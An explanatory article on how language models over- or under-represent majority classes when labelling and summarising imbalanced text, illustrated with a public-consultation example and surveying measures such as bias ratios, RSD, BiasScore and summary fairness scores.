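# Majority-class skew when language models classify and summarise imbalanced text

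## What it means for a model to over-represent the majority

People now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to label reviews as positive or negative, flag harmful posts, and summarise thousands of survey comments. These collections of text are usually imbalanced. For example, most reviews are positive and most posts are harmless. The largest category in a collection is the *majority class*, any smaller category is a *minority class*, and a category's true share of the collection is its *base rate*. *Majority-class skew* occurs when the majority class makes up a larger share of the model's output than of its input.

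This matters in public consultations, where a public body publishes a plan and anyone may comment on it. The UK government runs around 600 a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), an assessment by the Incubator for AI, a government team, of its own tool for analysing the responses.

Suppose, then, that 1,000 people reply to a consultation. Of these, 800 support the plan, 150 oppose it, and 50 raise some other concern without taking a side. The base rates are 80%, 15% and 5%. (Each reply here belongs to one category only. Real tools usually let a reply carry several themes.)

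These are shares of the replies and are weak evidence of public opinion. The Consultation Institute's *Do we pay too much attention to the statistics?* gives the example of a European Commission consultation on seasonal clock changes, in which 84% of 4.6 million respondents favoured ending them, though the respondents made up less than 1% of the EU's population. No model can correct for that, and a faithful analysis of the replies would still report 84%.

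The public body also can't decide what to do from the numbers alone. Consultations are not votes, as Hywel Dda University Health Board's *The nature of public consultation* puts it, and decision-makers need a robust account of contrary views. The 50 people with another concern may have noticed something the planners missed, so leaving them out can do more harm than their 5% share suggests.

### From a prompt to a label

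A *prompt* is the text that a user or program gives a model. For a labelling task, it usually contains an instruction, the permitted answers and the text to be labelled. The model then computes a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses the one-word film review "Amazing." as an example. The prompt ends where the sentiment label should go, and the researchers compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. These probabilities are the *label scores*, and the answer with the highest score becomes the label.

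Recording only the highest-scoring label discards information. A lukewarm consultation reply might score 0.55 for "support", 0.40 for "oppose" and 0.05 for "other", but the spreadsheet records only "support". If 100 replies all score like this, all 100 are counted as support, although the scores leaned only slightly that way. Reif and Schwartz (2024) make the same point in *Beyond Performance*, where they note that a 55/45 tilt looks harmless as an average but can decide every label.

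Labelling is *zero-shot* when the prompt contains only an instruction and the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term alongside "one-shot", for a prompt with one worked example, and "few-shot", for a prompt with as many as fit, which at the time meant 10 to 100. Each worked example, a text together with its label, is a *demonstration*. The model reads the demonstrations before it answers, but is not retrained on them.

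A model can also be more likely to give some answers than others regardless of the text, which is called *label bias*. When Zhao, Wallace and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of about 62%. Label bias is easily confused with majority-class skew, but it comes from the model and its prompt and exists before anyone chooses a collection. It inflates the majority only if the favoured label is also the majority label. A model biased towards "oppose" would exaggerate the dissent in the same 1,000 replies.

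### Repeating an imbalance and enlarging it

If 80% of replies support a plan, a model that reports 80% support is accurate, however one-sided the result looks, while a model that reports 90% over-represents the majority. Researchers drew this distinction for image classifiers well before language models took over such work. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports that women fill the cook's role in 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions. The 66% comes from the photo collection, and the model added the other 18 percentage points.

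Skew in this sense is a property of totals, which can be correct when errors in the individual labels happen to cancel. If a model mistakes 40 supporters for opponents and 40 opponents for supporters, it still reports the correct totals of 800, 150 and 50. There is no skew, but more than a quarter of the objections are labelled as support. Anyone who plans to read the objections as well as count them needs to check the individual labels.

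A labeller can enlarge the majority without making bad decisions. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, prove for an idealised two-class problem that even the most accurate possible classifier over-predicts the majority when the evidence in each item is weak. Suppose that in the consultation, 10% of supporters and 30% of opponents write nothing more definite than "something has to change, I suppose". That is 80 supporters and 45 opponents, or 125 replies. Opponents are three times as likely to use the phrase, but there are so many more supporters that each of these replies still has a 64% chance of coming from one. A labeller that maximises the number of correct labels therefore marks all 125 as "support". If every other label is right, the totals are 845 in support and 105 opposed.

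When a reply gives only weak evidence of its class, a classifier gets the most labels right by favouring the majority. In an idealised problem with two classes, this lean grows quickly as the evidence weakens. With a 75% majority and class averages half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier picks the majority almost every time. It would favour neither class if they were equal in size. Labelling each reply as accurately as possible can therefore conflict with counting each class accurately across the collection, and someone has to choose between these goals.

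The labeller in this example had an advantage because it had the ratio of supporters to opponents, 800 to 150. A language model may not have that information.

### What the model can know of the imbalance

Four common tasks differ in how much of the 800/150/50 split reaches the model. The skewed outputs in the table are invented examples of what the problem would look like.

| Task | What the prompt reveals of the split | Faithful output | Skewed output |
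|---|---|---|---|
| Label one reply at a time, zero-shot | Nothing | About 800, 150 and 50 labels | 880, 95 and 25 labels |
| Label one reply at a time after demonstrations | The mix of labels among the demonstrations, which may not match the collection | About 800, 150 and 50 labels, whatever the mix | 930, 60 and 10 labels after eight "support" demonstrations out of ten |
| Read all the replies and summarise them | Every reply, but no ready-made count | Most respondents support the plan, about one in seven object, and a few raise another concern, which the summary names | A page on the benefits of the plan, a clause about "some reservations", and no third concern |
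| Answer the same question 1,000 times | Whatever the prompt states, for instance the percentages themselves | About 800, 150 and 50 answers | 1,000 answers of "support" |

British government tools do something close to zero-shot labelling. Consult, the Incubator for AI's tool, draws up a list of themes from all the responses to a consultation. Officials edit the list, a language model assigns themes to each response, and a dashboard counts them. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. It assigns a theme to a response only if a majority of several models agree, and the department treats the resulting theme shares as estimates with confidence intervals.

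When each prompt contains a single reply, the model cannot infer from the prompt that support is common in the collection, so any skew towards "support" must have another cause. Label bias could favour "support", or objections could be harder to recognise, as when a polite opponent opens with two sentences of praise. Equal error rates would instead shrink the majority, because it has more members to misclassify. If the model mistakes one supporter in ten for an opponent and one opponent in ten for a supporter, support loses 80 replies and gains only 15. The totals change from 800 supporters and 150 opponents to 735 and 215. An inflated majority in this setting therefore needs a more specific explanation than a general tendency to make mistakes.

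**Demonstrations** can give the model information about the base rate. Ten drawn at random from the replies will contain eight "support" labels on average, which is noisy but real evidence of the overall mix. Using that evidence to label ambiguous replies is then defensible, for the reason that Leino and colleagues give. Ten demonstrations that an analyst picked by hand may carry no such information, and the model cannot tell the difference unless the prompt explains how the analyst chose them. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues use the term *majority label bias* for the shift of predictions towards the most frequent label among the demonstrations. Random selection can also leave out small categories. About 60% of random sets of ten would include no reply from the 50 people with another concern, so the model would have to label such replies without an example.

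In summarising, the whole imbalance is in the prompt, but over-representation is harder to measure in the output because prose has no labels to count. One standard is *proportional representation*, by which each view's share of the summary equals its share of the input. Applied strictly to a ten-sentence summary, it gives a view that makes up 5% of the input half a sentence. *Coverage* requires only that the view appear, however briefly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 models as summarisers of public opinion and scores *representativeness*, the degree to which a summary captures the meaning of one person's opinion. All three standards respond to the pressure that limited space puts on a summariser to favour the majority. If 800 of 1,000 respondents support a plan, the sentence "respondents broadly welcomed the plan" represents all 800, while any sentence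 about the other 200 represents far fewer people.

**Asking a model the same question many times** can over-represent the majority even without a collection of texts. Researchers do this to simulate survey respondents, and developers do it to generate artificial data. For example, a prompt might state what percentage of people support a policy and ask for one respondent's answer, and a program might send that prompt 1,000 times. If most people support the policy, "support" is a reasonable answer to each call, but 1,000 answers of "support" leave out everyone who opposes it. This is *mode collapse*, in which repeated outputs concentrate on the most likely answer. It can happen even when the model has the right proportions available. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a model that described a 70/30 split correctly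 but gave the 70% answer in all 200 calls.

Repeating the same answer is a fault only when the task calls for variety. If a model is asked 1,000 times whether one plainly hostile reply supports a plan, it should answer "no" every time.

### Why accuracy hides the skew

Accuracy, the share of all items that get the correct label, is the figure people quote most often for a labelling system, but it can be nearly worthless on imbalanced text. If 800 of 1,000 replies are "support", a program that labels every reply "support" without reading it is 80% accurate, yet it finds none of the 200 minority replies. The failure shows up in *recall*, the share of a category's true members that the model labels correctly, which is 100% for "support" and zero for every other category.

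Any real system that labels these replies should be compared with this always-majority baseline. An accuracy of 85% is only five points above the baseline's 80%, which is achieved without reading the replies. The table compares the baseline with two invented labellers.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Support found (of 800) | Opposition found (of 150) | Other concern found (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
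| Always "support" | 80% | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally good on every category | 80% | 640 | 120 | 40 |
| Leans towards "support" | 88% | 800 | 75 | 5 |

The first two labellers have the same accuracy but otherwise behave very differently. The third is eight points more accurate, so a buyer who compared accuracy alone would choose it. But it misses 120 of the 200 minority replies, including 45 of the 50 that raise another concern, and if it labels all 120 as support, it reports 92% support. The even-handed labeller puts 160 supporters in the wrong categories and so overstates dissent, but it would be far more useful to an official who wants to know what the objectors wrote.

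Optimising for accuracy worsens the skew towards the majority. Zhao, Wang and colleagues note that a classifier trained only for accuracy learns to predict the majority label every time, because mistakes on the few minority items barely lower its score. A zero-shot language model has not been trained this way on the collection at hand, but its users can create the same pressure by trying twenty prompts and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. Researchers who judge remedies by accuracy run a similar risk. Reif and Schwartz warn that one correction can raise accuracy while leaving substantial label bias, and another can remove most of the bias while barely changing accuracy.

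Measures better than plain accuracy can have the same problem. The Incubator for AI scores the overlap between the themes its tool assigned to a response and those a human reviewer chose, then averages the scores, counting each response equally. This is fair, but in a collection like the example, 80% of the average would come from supporters. The team also checks whether the tool and the reviewers rank themes in the same order, but excludes themes that fewer than 5% of responses mention. The exclusion is sensible because a handful of replies can move a rare theme several places, and rare themes affect the overall reading less. In the example, the concern appears in 50 replies, exactly at the threshold, so one fewer would exclude it from the ranking check.

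## Choosing a target and measuring the skew

Measuring skew requires a target to compare the output with. The target is easy to choose for labels because the number of replies marked "oppose" should match the number of people who oppose. It is harder to choose for summaries because space is limited and people disagree about how to divide it.

### Three targets for a summary

**Proportional representation** gives each view the same share of the summary as it has of the input. One argument for it is that a group that loses space in a summary also loses much of its audience, because, as Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) point out in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, readers see far more of what a summary includes than of what it leaves out. Proportional space also lets readers judge roughly how common each view is from the length it gets.

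**Equal space** gives each view the same length in the summary, however common it is. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021), a paper on how readers perceive fairness in summaries, traces the idea to the moral argument for redressing undeserved inequalities, such as those of birth. In consultations there is also a more practical reason for it, because the 80/15/5 split is partly an accident of who chose to respond. An official who wants to compare the arguments may also prefer to read each side at the same length.

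**Coverage** requires only that a view appear in the summary. It suits a reader who is looking for problems, since one clause about drainage is enough to send an official to the 50 replies that mention it. But a page of praise with five words of dissent also meets this target.

The same summary can pass by one target and fail by another:

> Most respondents supported the plan. About one in seven opposed it. A few raised a separate concern about drainage.

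The summary passes on coverage because it includes every view, and on equal space because it gives each view one sentence. It fails badly on proportional representation, because support fills a third of the sentences and should fill 80%. Yet readers would not conclude that the replies split evenly three ways, because "most", "about one in seven" and "a few" give the proportions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to proportional space in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*.

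The case for proportional space is stronger without such words. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine ten people, nine of whom hold one view and one the opposite. They call it "highly misleading" to give each view a statement of equal length. Their rule, adapted from the theory of committee elections, entitles a group of *x* people out of *n* to *x*/*n* of the available length, so the nine get nine-tenths of it.

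Repetition causes a different problem. Li and colleagues describe a set of reviews in which 67% are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative 33% spread evenly over four points. Filling two-thirds of the summary with praise means repeating a point. The authors prefer a summary that repeats nothing and covers about as much of what each side said. Their measure, *Equal Coverage*, is stricter than coverage in the plain sense:

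Equal Coverage = (1/K) Σ |c − cₖ|

Here K is the number of groups, cₖ is the average probability that a text from group k entails a sentence of the summary, and c is the same average over all the texts. Zero is a perfect score. In the three-sentence summary above, each reply matches one sentence in three, so every cₖ is a third and the score is zero. If the second sentence had instead said that people opposed the plan over parking, and only 30 of the 150 opponents had mentioned parking, the opponents' figure would drop to one-fifteenth. (Strictly, no single reply entails that *most* respondents supported the plan, so the score depends on a lenient entailment model.)

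Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with proportional representation on 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of product reviews where the two disagreed. Human raters agreed with Equal Coverage on 17 summaries and with proportional representation on 8. This is modest support for Equal Coverage, because the raters had first listed every unique opinion in the reviews, which may have made them less likely to count repeats.

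For a consultation, a reasonable compromise is to state the proportions as numbers and use the prose for the arguments.

### Counting the labels

Let pₖ be the true share of category k in the collection and qₖ its share of the model's labels. The *bias ratio* is qₖ/pₖ, or how often the model assigns a label divided by how often human annotators do. The term comes from *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media comments. Suppose the true counts for the 1,000 consultation replies are 800 "support", 150 "oppose" and 50 "other", and a model's counts are 860, 115 and 25. The bias ratios are then 1.08, 0.77 and 0.50.

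The *total variation distance* combines the differences into one number:

distance = ½ Σ |qₖ − pₖ| = ½ (0.060 + 0.035 + 0.025) = 0.06

A distance of 0.06 means that at least 6% of the labels, or 60 replies, would have to change to restore the true totals. It doesn't show whether the model overcounted or undercounted the majority. A model that reported 740, 185 and 75 would also score 0.06, even though it undercounted the majority. The distance should therefore be reported with the majority's own gap, which is +6 percentage points in the first case and −6 in the second.

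The majority's bias ratio is a poor warning sign because it has so little room to rise. For a category with a base rate of 80% it cannot exceed 1.25. In a sample of 500 comments, human annotators marked 46 as hateful, and the four models that Pramanik and colleagues tested marked 14 on average. The ratio is 1.07 for "not hateful", which looks harmless, and 0.30 for "hateful". (The paper's running text gives 0.20 for hateful comments, but its counts give 0.30.)

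Averaging over models can hide even more. In the same sample, the human annotators labelled 90 comments negative, Claude labelled 231, and the other three models labelled between 19 and 29 each. The average ratio for negative sentiment is 0.84, which looks like a mild shortfall even though no model's own ratio was close to that.

When a text can carry several labels, as in most consultation tools, the shares no longer add up to one and the distance can't be used. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a gap in percentage points for each label. Six models labelled texts about homelessness, and all six overused the label for residents' opposition to nearby shelters, by 11.5 points on average. Macro-F1, the usual quality score, was a poor guide to how much the models differed in this overuse. It combines recall with the share of a label's uses that are correct,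 then averages over labels. Qwen 2.5 7B trailed GPT-4.1 by about ten points on macro-F1, but its gap on the opposition label was 27.4 points, against 4.0 for GPT-4.1.

All of these figures compare totals, so they miss errors that cancel out. The two invented labellers below both produce totals of 860, 115 and 25, so they have the same bias ratios and the same distance.

| Labeller | Support found (of 800) | Opposition found (of 150) | Other concern found (of 50) | Accuracy | RSD |
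|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 115 | 25 | 94% | 0.29 |
| B | 740 | 75 | 5 | 82% | 0.56 |

Labeller A's only mistake is to label 60 minority replies "support". Labeller B does this to 120 minority replies but also puts 60 supporters' replies in the minority categories, so both overcount support by 60. The difference between them is visible only in recall by class, which for B is 93% for support, 50% for opposition and 10% for the other concern. Of the 25 replies B labels "other", 20 are from supporters.

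### Uneven accuracy and lopsided scores

The last column of the table is the *relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy*, or RSD, one of two measures that Reif and Schwartz use for label bias:

RSD = √[(1/K) Σ (aₖ − a)²] / a

Here aₖ is the recall of category k and a is the accuracy over all the texts. RSD is zero when the model does equally well on every category and grows as recall becomes uneven. Of the three labellers in the earlier accuracy table, the one that always answers "support" scores 0.83, the even-handed one scores 0, and the one that leans towards support scores 0.57, despite having the highest accuracy. RSD does not show which categories have low recall, so a model that failed mainly on the majority category would also have a high RSD.

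The other measure, *BiasScore*, uses the probabilities behind the labels:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |mₖ − 1/K|

Here mₖ is the average probability that the model assigns to label k. Reif and Schwartz average over the texts in each true category and then across categories, so every category counts equally. A model that labelled everything correctly with full confidence would have an mₖ of 1/K for every label and a BiasScore of zero.

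The BiasScore estimate uses 32 labelled texts per task, which is few for an imbalanced collection. If a category makes up 5% of the collection, a random sample of 32 would miss it about one time in five, and the method then leaves that category out of the average.

The two measures can disagree in either direction. A 55/45 tilt towards "support" on every reply makes every label "support". In a collection with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, BiasScore is then only 0.05, but RSD is 1.0.

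Suppose a model gives supporters' replies a probability of 0.95 for "support" and opponents' replies 0.45. Every label is right, so RSD is zero, but the average probability of "support" is 0.70 and BiasScore is 0.20. If the opponents' objections were slightly vaguer, their probability of "support" would rise above 0.5 and the model would start to mislabel them as support.

Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both RSD and BiasScore, which often moved in opposite directions in their experiments after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). The counts are still needed because both measures describe how a model treats the categories, while majority-class skew also depends on how large the categories are.

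### Agreement tests that a constant answer can pass

People often check how well a model agrees with human annotators before letting it replace them. On imbalanced data, a model can pass this check by always giving the most common answer.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) demonstrate the problem on their own procedure. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 texts. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each text, whether the model or the omitted person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both. The model beats a person if its success rate is significantly higher than that person's rate minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The model passes the test if it beats at least half of the people.

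In one example, texts are rated for consistency from one to five, and 89% of the majority votes are "5". A model that always answers "5" ties with the human annotators on nearly all of these texts. If we assume for simplicity that the annotators always agree with one another, their success rate is 100% and the model's is 89%. With 100 texts and an allowance of 20 percentage points, the model passes comfortably.

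*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects the skew. Each text gets a weight equal to one divided by the share of texts with the same majority label. A text rated "5" gets a weight of 1/0.89, or about 1.1, and a text whose rating makes up 2% of the sample gets a weight of 50. Only four of the five ratings occur in this dataset, so after weighting, each counts for a quarter of the result. The success rate of a model that always answers "5" falls from 89% to 25%, which is too low to pass.

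Weighting the texts reduces the effective sample size, which Calderon and colleagues calculate as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a text's weight. For 100 texts with these ratings, the formula gives about 14, because a few rare cases carry most of the weight. A lopsided collection therefore needs either many more human labels than the 50 to 100 used in the ordinary test, or a sample that takes extra texts from the small categories.

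Agreement among several models is no safer. When the four models in *MultiSoc-4D* judged sarcasm, their rate of unanimous agreement was 96% for "no" and zero for "yes". Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about −0.001.

### Turning a summary into shares

A summary has no labels to count, so researchers have to create some. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, did this for summaries of political tweets already labelled left or right. They used GPT-3.5 to split each summary into simple sentences with one opinion each. A classifier trained on political tweets then marked each sentence as left or right, and the researchers compared the shares with those of the input. Some summaries followed a template that uses the phrase "the minority", and the researchers gave sentences with that phrase half the weight of the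 others. This adjustment is crude because it gives sentences about a 5% minority the same weight as sentences about a 45% minority.

Each step adds error. Splitting text into claims changes the balance because a side gets more weight when its points are listed. The sentence "Respondents liked the new route, the longer hours and the lower fares, but some objected to the cost" mentions both sides, but it becomes three favourable claims and one unfavourable one. The classifier can also only answer left or right, so it must assign even a neutral remark to one side.

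The classifier also makes mistakes. The one used by Huang and colleagues was right on 91.6% of test tweets, and it may do worse on sentences from summaries, which read differently. Even at 91.6% accuracy, if it errs equally often in both directions, it pulls every result towards an even split. A summary in which 80% of the claims lean left would appear to have 75%. If 75% of the input tweets leaned left, the summary would look proportional despite a real skew of five points. Anyone using this method should therefore check the classifier against a hand-labelled sample of claims from summaries.

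*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses automatic measures that do not split the summary into claims. One version scores how closely the whole summary matches all the text from each group and converts the scores into shares. A setting called the temperature controls how lopsided those shares are. The researchers chose 0.1 because it gave the closest match to the shares counted by human annotators, who checked claims that a tool had extracted from the summaries and worked out each group's share. On tweets about an allergy drug, the automatic and human shares had a correlation of about 0.91. But the size of any reported skew depends on the temperature, and a value that fits drug tweets may not fit consultation replies.

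The representativeness score mentioned earlier needs no shares at all.

### Four measures for summaries

With pₖ now the share of view k in the input and qₖ its share of the summary, Huang and colleagues define the *second-order statistical parity difference*, or second-order SPD, for two groups:

second-order SPD = ½ [(p(left) − p(right)) − (q(left) − q(right))]

This equals p(left) − q(left) because the shares of the two groups add up to one. If 75% of the tweets and 90% of the summary lean left, the result is −0.15. A negative value means the summary leans further left than the input, and a positive value means it leans further right.

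Averaging a signed left-right score can hide majority-class skew. A summariser that always exaggerated the larger side would score negative on mostly left-leaning inputs and positive on mostly right-leaning ones, so its average over a balanced test set could be zero. To detect the skew, an evaluator has to base the sign on which side is the majority in each input, rather than on left and right.

The possible range is uneven too. A summary of an input that is 75% left-leaning can overstate the left's share by at most 0.25 but understate it by up to 0.75, so large scores are much easier to reach by favouring the minority.

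The other three measures come from Zhang and colleagues and work for any number of views. Suppose, for example, that a summary of the consultation has nine claims in support, one in opposition and none about the other concern. The input shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, and the summary shares are 90%, 10% and 0%.

- **Binary Unfair Rate** is the proportion of summaries that under-represent at least one view. A view is under-represented if qₖ < τpₖ, where τ is a tolerance that Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. Opposition would need at least 12% of this summary and the other concern at least 4%. Both fall short, so the summary counts as unfair.
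- **Unfair Error Rate** is the average shortfall, (1/K) Σ max(0, pₖ − qₖ). The shortfalls here are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, and the rate is 0.033.
- **Second-Order Fairness** measures how unevenly the shortfalls fall on the different views. It is the average distance of each shortfall from their mean, which here comes to 0.022. Zero means that every view loses equally.

Lower is better for all three, but each has a pitfall. Testing whether a summary includes every view requires a tolerance slightly above zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest a tolerance of zero for users who only want every view to appear, but under their formula that value passes every summary, including one that leaves a view out.

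The Unfair Error Rate equals the total variation distance divided by the number of views, as long as the shares add up to one. The same distance therefore gives a lower rate when there are more views, so a rate for two views is not comparable with a rate for five.

Second-Order Fairness is the most confusing of the three. For a single summary with two views whose shares add up to one, its formula always gives the same number as the Unfair Error Rate. Yet Zhang and colleagues report 0.17 percentage points for Second-Order Fairness and 7.53 for the Unfair Error Rate when GPT-3.5 summarises the drug tweets, grouped by men and women. They probably averaged each group's shortfall over the whole dataset before comparing the groups. That is a sensible way to check whether one group loses more often, but it isn't what the printed formula measures.

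Later papers add to the confusion. *Less Is More?* (2025) and *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) both describe the Binary Unfair Rate as the proportion of summaries that are *fair*, which would make higher scores better. *REFER* nonetheless treats lower scores as fairer, in line with the original definition. Both papers also describe Second-Order Fairness as a variance, as the original paper's text does, but the original formula averages absolute distances without squaring them. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking how each paper calculated them.

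### How length alone forces omissions

Some summaries score badly because they are too short for any model to represent the views proportionally. In a five-sentence summary of the consultation, proportional representation would give four sentences to support, three-quarters of a sentence to opposition and a quarter of a sentence to the other concern. If each sentence deals with one view, the summary cannot match these proportions.

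| Sentences for support, opposition, other | Every view appears | Distance from input shares | Unfair at a tolerance of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | No | 0.05 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 1 | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |
| 4, 1, 1 | Yes | 0.13 | No |
| 16, 3, 1 | Yes | 0 | No |

The five-sentence summary closest to the true proportions leaves out the 50 people with another concern. Giving them a sentence quadruples the distance from the true proportions, because a 5% view then fills 20% of the summary and support drops to 60%. No five-sentence summary of this kind can pass the Binary Unfair Rate, because support would need four sentences and each of the other two views would need one, for a total of six. Matching the true proportions exactly would take twenty sentences.

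The same arithmetic applies to methods that guarantee proportionality. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), which Boehmer and colleagues extend, condenses the opinions of 100 participants into five statements. Each statement represents 20 people, so a like-minded group of five is too small to be guaranteed a statement.

An evaluator should therefore work out the best possible score at the given length before attributing an omission to the model. Longer summaries are not always fairer, however. When Zhang and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's summaries of the drug tweets, one-sentence summaries were the least fair, as expected from the rounding argument, but three-sentence summaries were fairer than five-sentence ones.

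Sentences are also a coarse unit, since one sentence can mention several views. Boehmer and colleagues instead set the budget in words, such as 100 words for the whole summary. A group of 50 people out of 1,000 is then due five words, which is enough for "A few worry about drainage."

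## Labelling texts one at a time without examples

A zero-shot labeller given one reply at a time cannot determine which category is the largest, but it can still assign that category too often or too rarely. In experiments, models over-assigned the largest category in one collection and badly under-assigned it in another. In one case, two models were given the same comments and instructions, and one over-assigned the category while the other under-assigned it. The size of the category and the model's mistakes together explain much of the conflict between these results.

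### What error rates do to the totals

Two rates determine how many texts a model puts into a category. One is recall, r. The other is the *false positive rate*, f, which is the share of texts outside the category that the model wrongly puts into it. If the category's base rate is t, then

predicted share = rt + f(1 − t)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula at Pinterest, where a language model helps estimate how much of what users see breaks the platform's rules.

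For the 50 consultation replies that raise another concern, t is 5%. A labeller with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 finds 45 of them and wrongly adds about 47 of the other 950 replies, so its estimate is 9.25%, and about half the replies it puts in the category don't belong there. A more cautious labeller, with a recall of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.01, finds 25 and wrongly adds 9 or 10, so its estimate is 3.45%.

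The total is right only if the labeller wrongly adds as many texts as it misses, which happens when

t = f / (1 − r + f)

The labeller over-counts categories rarer than this crossing point and under-counts more common ones. The crossing point is 33% for the labeller with 90% recall and about 2% for the cautious one.

| True share | Reported at r = 0.90, f = 0.05 | Reported at r = 0.50, f = 0.01 |
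|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| 15% | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 40.2% |

The middle column describes a labeller that gets 90% of every category right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two. Such mistakes pull every category towards the same size, so the crossing point is one-third with three categories, and 1/K with K categories, whatever the recall.

A model inflates an 80% majority only if its mistakes are very one-sided. Supporters outnumber other respondents four to one, so the false positive rate for "support" has to be more than four times the share of supporters that the model misses. A model that misses 10% of supporters would have to label more than 40% of the other replies "support" to inflate the majority.

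For very rare categories, the false positive rate matters far more than recall, because false positives can make the reported share many times too large, while low recall can at most reduce it to zero. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that accounts for 0.1% of views. With a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reported share is 90% too high.

### When the majority label is also the default

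The best-documented case of an inflated majority is the Bengali benchmark MultiSoc-4D. Pramanik and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. On the 500 comments that people also labelled, the models' average bias ratio was 1.22 for the topic "Other" and 1.23 for "Neutral" sentiment. These were the largest topic and sentiment classes, with 58% and 63% of the human labels. The ratio was only 0.40 for positive comments, 0.38 for sarcastic ones and, as noted above, 0.30 for hateful ones.

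However, "Other" and "Neutral" were also the required answers in unclear cases. For hatefulness and sarcasm, the default was "No", again the majority class. The models' prompt also told them to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. Because the default was the majority class on every question, the experiment can't distinguish a preference for common answers from a tendency to choose the default.

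Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, which is plausible, but they did not test a prompt without the default rule. The human annotators had the same rule, so it can explain the gap only if the models applied it more often than people did.

Claude underused the labels "Other" and "Neutral", while the other three models overused them given the same instructions and comments. Claude labelled 169 comments "Other" where people chose that label for 291, and 173 "Neutral" where people chose it for 316. Its ratios were therefore 0.58 and 0.55, while those of the other models ran from 1.34 to 1.52 for "Other" and from 1.41 to 1.49 for "Neutral". Claude still under-reported hateful comments, marking 26 where people marked 46.

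On average, the models missed 37 of the 46 hateful comments, a recall of about 0.20. They also wrongly marked about five other comments as hateful, a false positive rate of about 1%. At these rates, the formula gives a crossing point of 1.3%, so a labeller would under-count hateful comments in any collection where they made up more than that share of the total.

MultiSoc-4D does not strictly test labelling texts one at a time without examples. The models received the comments in a file, so they may have seen many at once, and the guidelines contained worked examples. These examples do not obviously favour the default labels, since only one of the four fully labelled comments was "Other" and only one was "Neutral".

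The ratios of 1.22 and 1.23 may not hold for the whole collection. Across all the labels the models produced for the benchmark, 51.8% of topics were "Other" and 65.3% of sentiments were "Neutral", which is close to the human shares. The corresponding figures for the 500 comments were 71% and 77%, but those comments were a stratified sample, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

### When models miss the majority

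*COBias and Debias* (Lin and You, 2024) reports a much larger error in the other direction. The models had to label descriptions that mention two drugs as either "Negative", meaning no interaction, or one of four kinds of interaction. The paper reports that about 90% of the items are "Negative", though its counts give 83% (4,737 of 5,716). Llama-2-13B assigned that label to 36% of the items and GPT-3.5 to only 16%.

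The prompt listed the options and asked for the most suitable answer, and nothing in it made "Negative" the default. It also contained one worked example, so this was not quite zero-shot labelling. The result shows that a model can drastically under-count a majority, but both models are long out of date, so it is poor evidence of how current models would handle the task.

The two models failed in different ways. Llama-2-13B labelled 37% of the pairs without an interaction "Negative", and 32% of the pairs with one, so its labels depended very little on the text. Its crossing point for "Negative" was 34%, compared with the 20% expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the five labels. The model therefore leaned slightly towards "Negative", but it still under-counted the label because the true share, 83%, was far above the crossing point.

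GPT-3.5's label bias favoured the rarest category over the majority. It answered "Interaction" for 41% of the items, although only 1.7% belonged to that category. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked about the drugs' "interaction relation".

Lin and You also ran the task with a different prompt and determined the model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the label words. Llama-2-13B's recall for "Negative" was then 0.0%, averaged over three different demonstrations. The size of the shortfall evidently depended on the prompt and on how the researchers read the answer.

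### Collections with no majority

Label bias is easier to detect in a balanced collection, which has no majority class for the model to over-predict. One of Lin and You's tests used 5,000 news articles, divided almost equally between world news, sport, business and technology. In one run, Llama-2-13B labelled 43% of the articles "Business" and 5% "Tech". It labelled 822 of the 1,240 technology articles "Business".

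This prompt also contained a demonstration, and the choice of demonstration affected recall. Recall for technology was 19% in this run but averaged 48% over three runs with different demonstrations.

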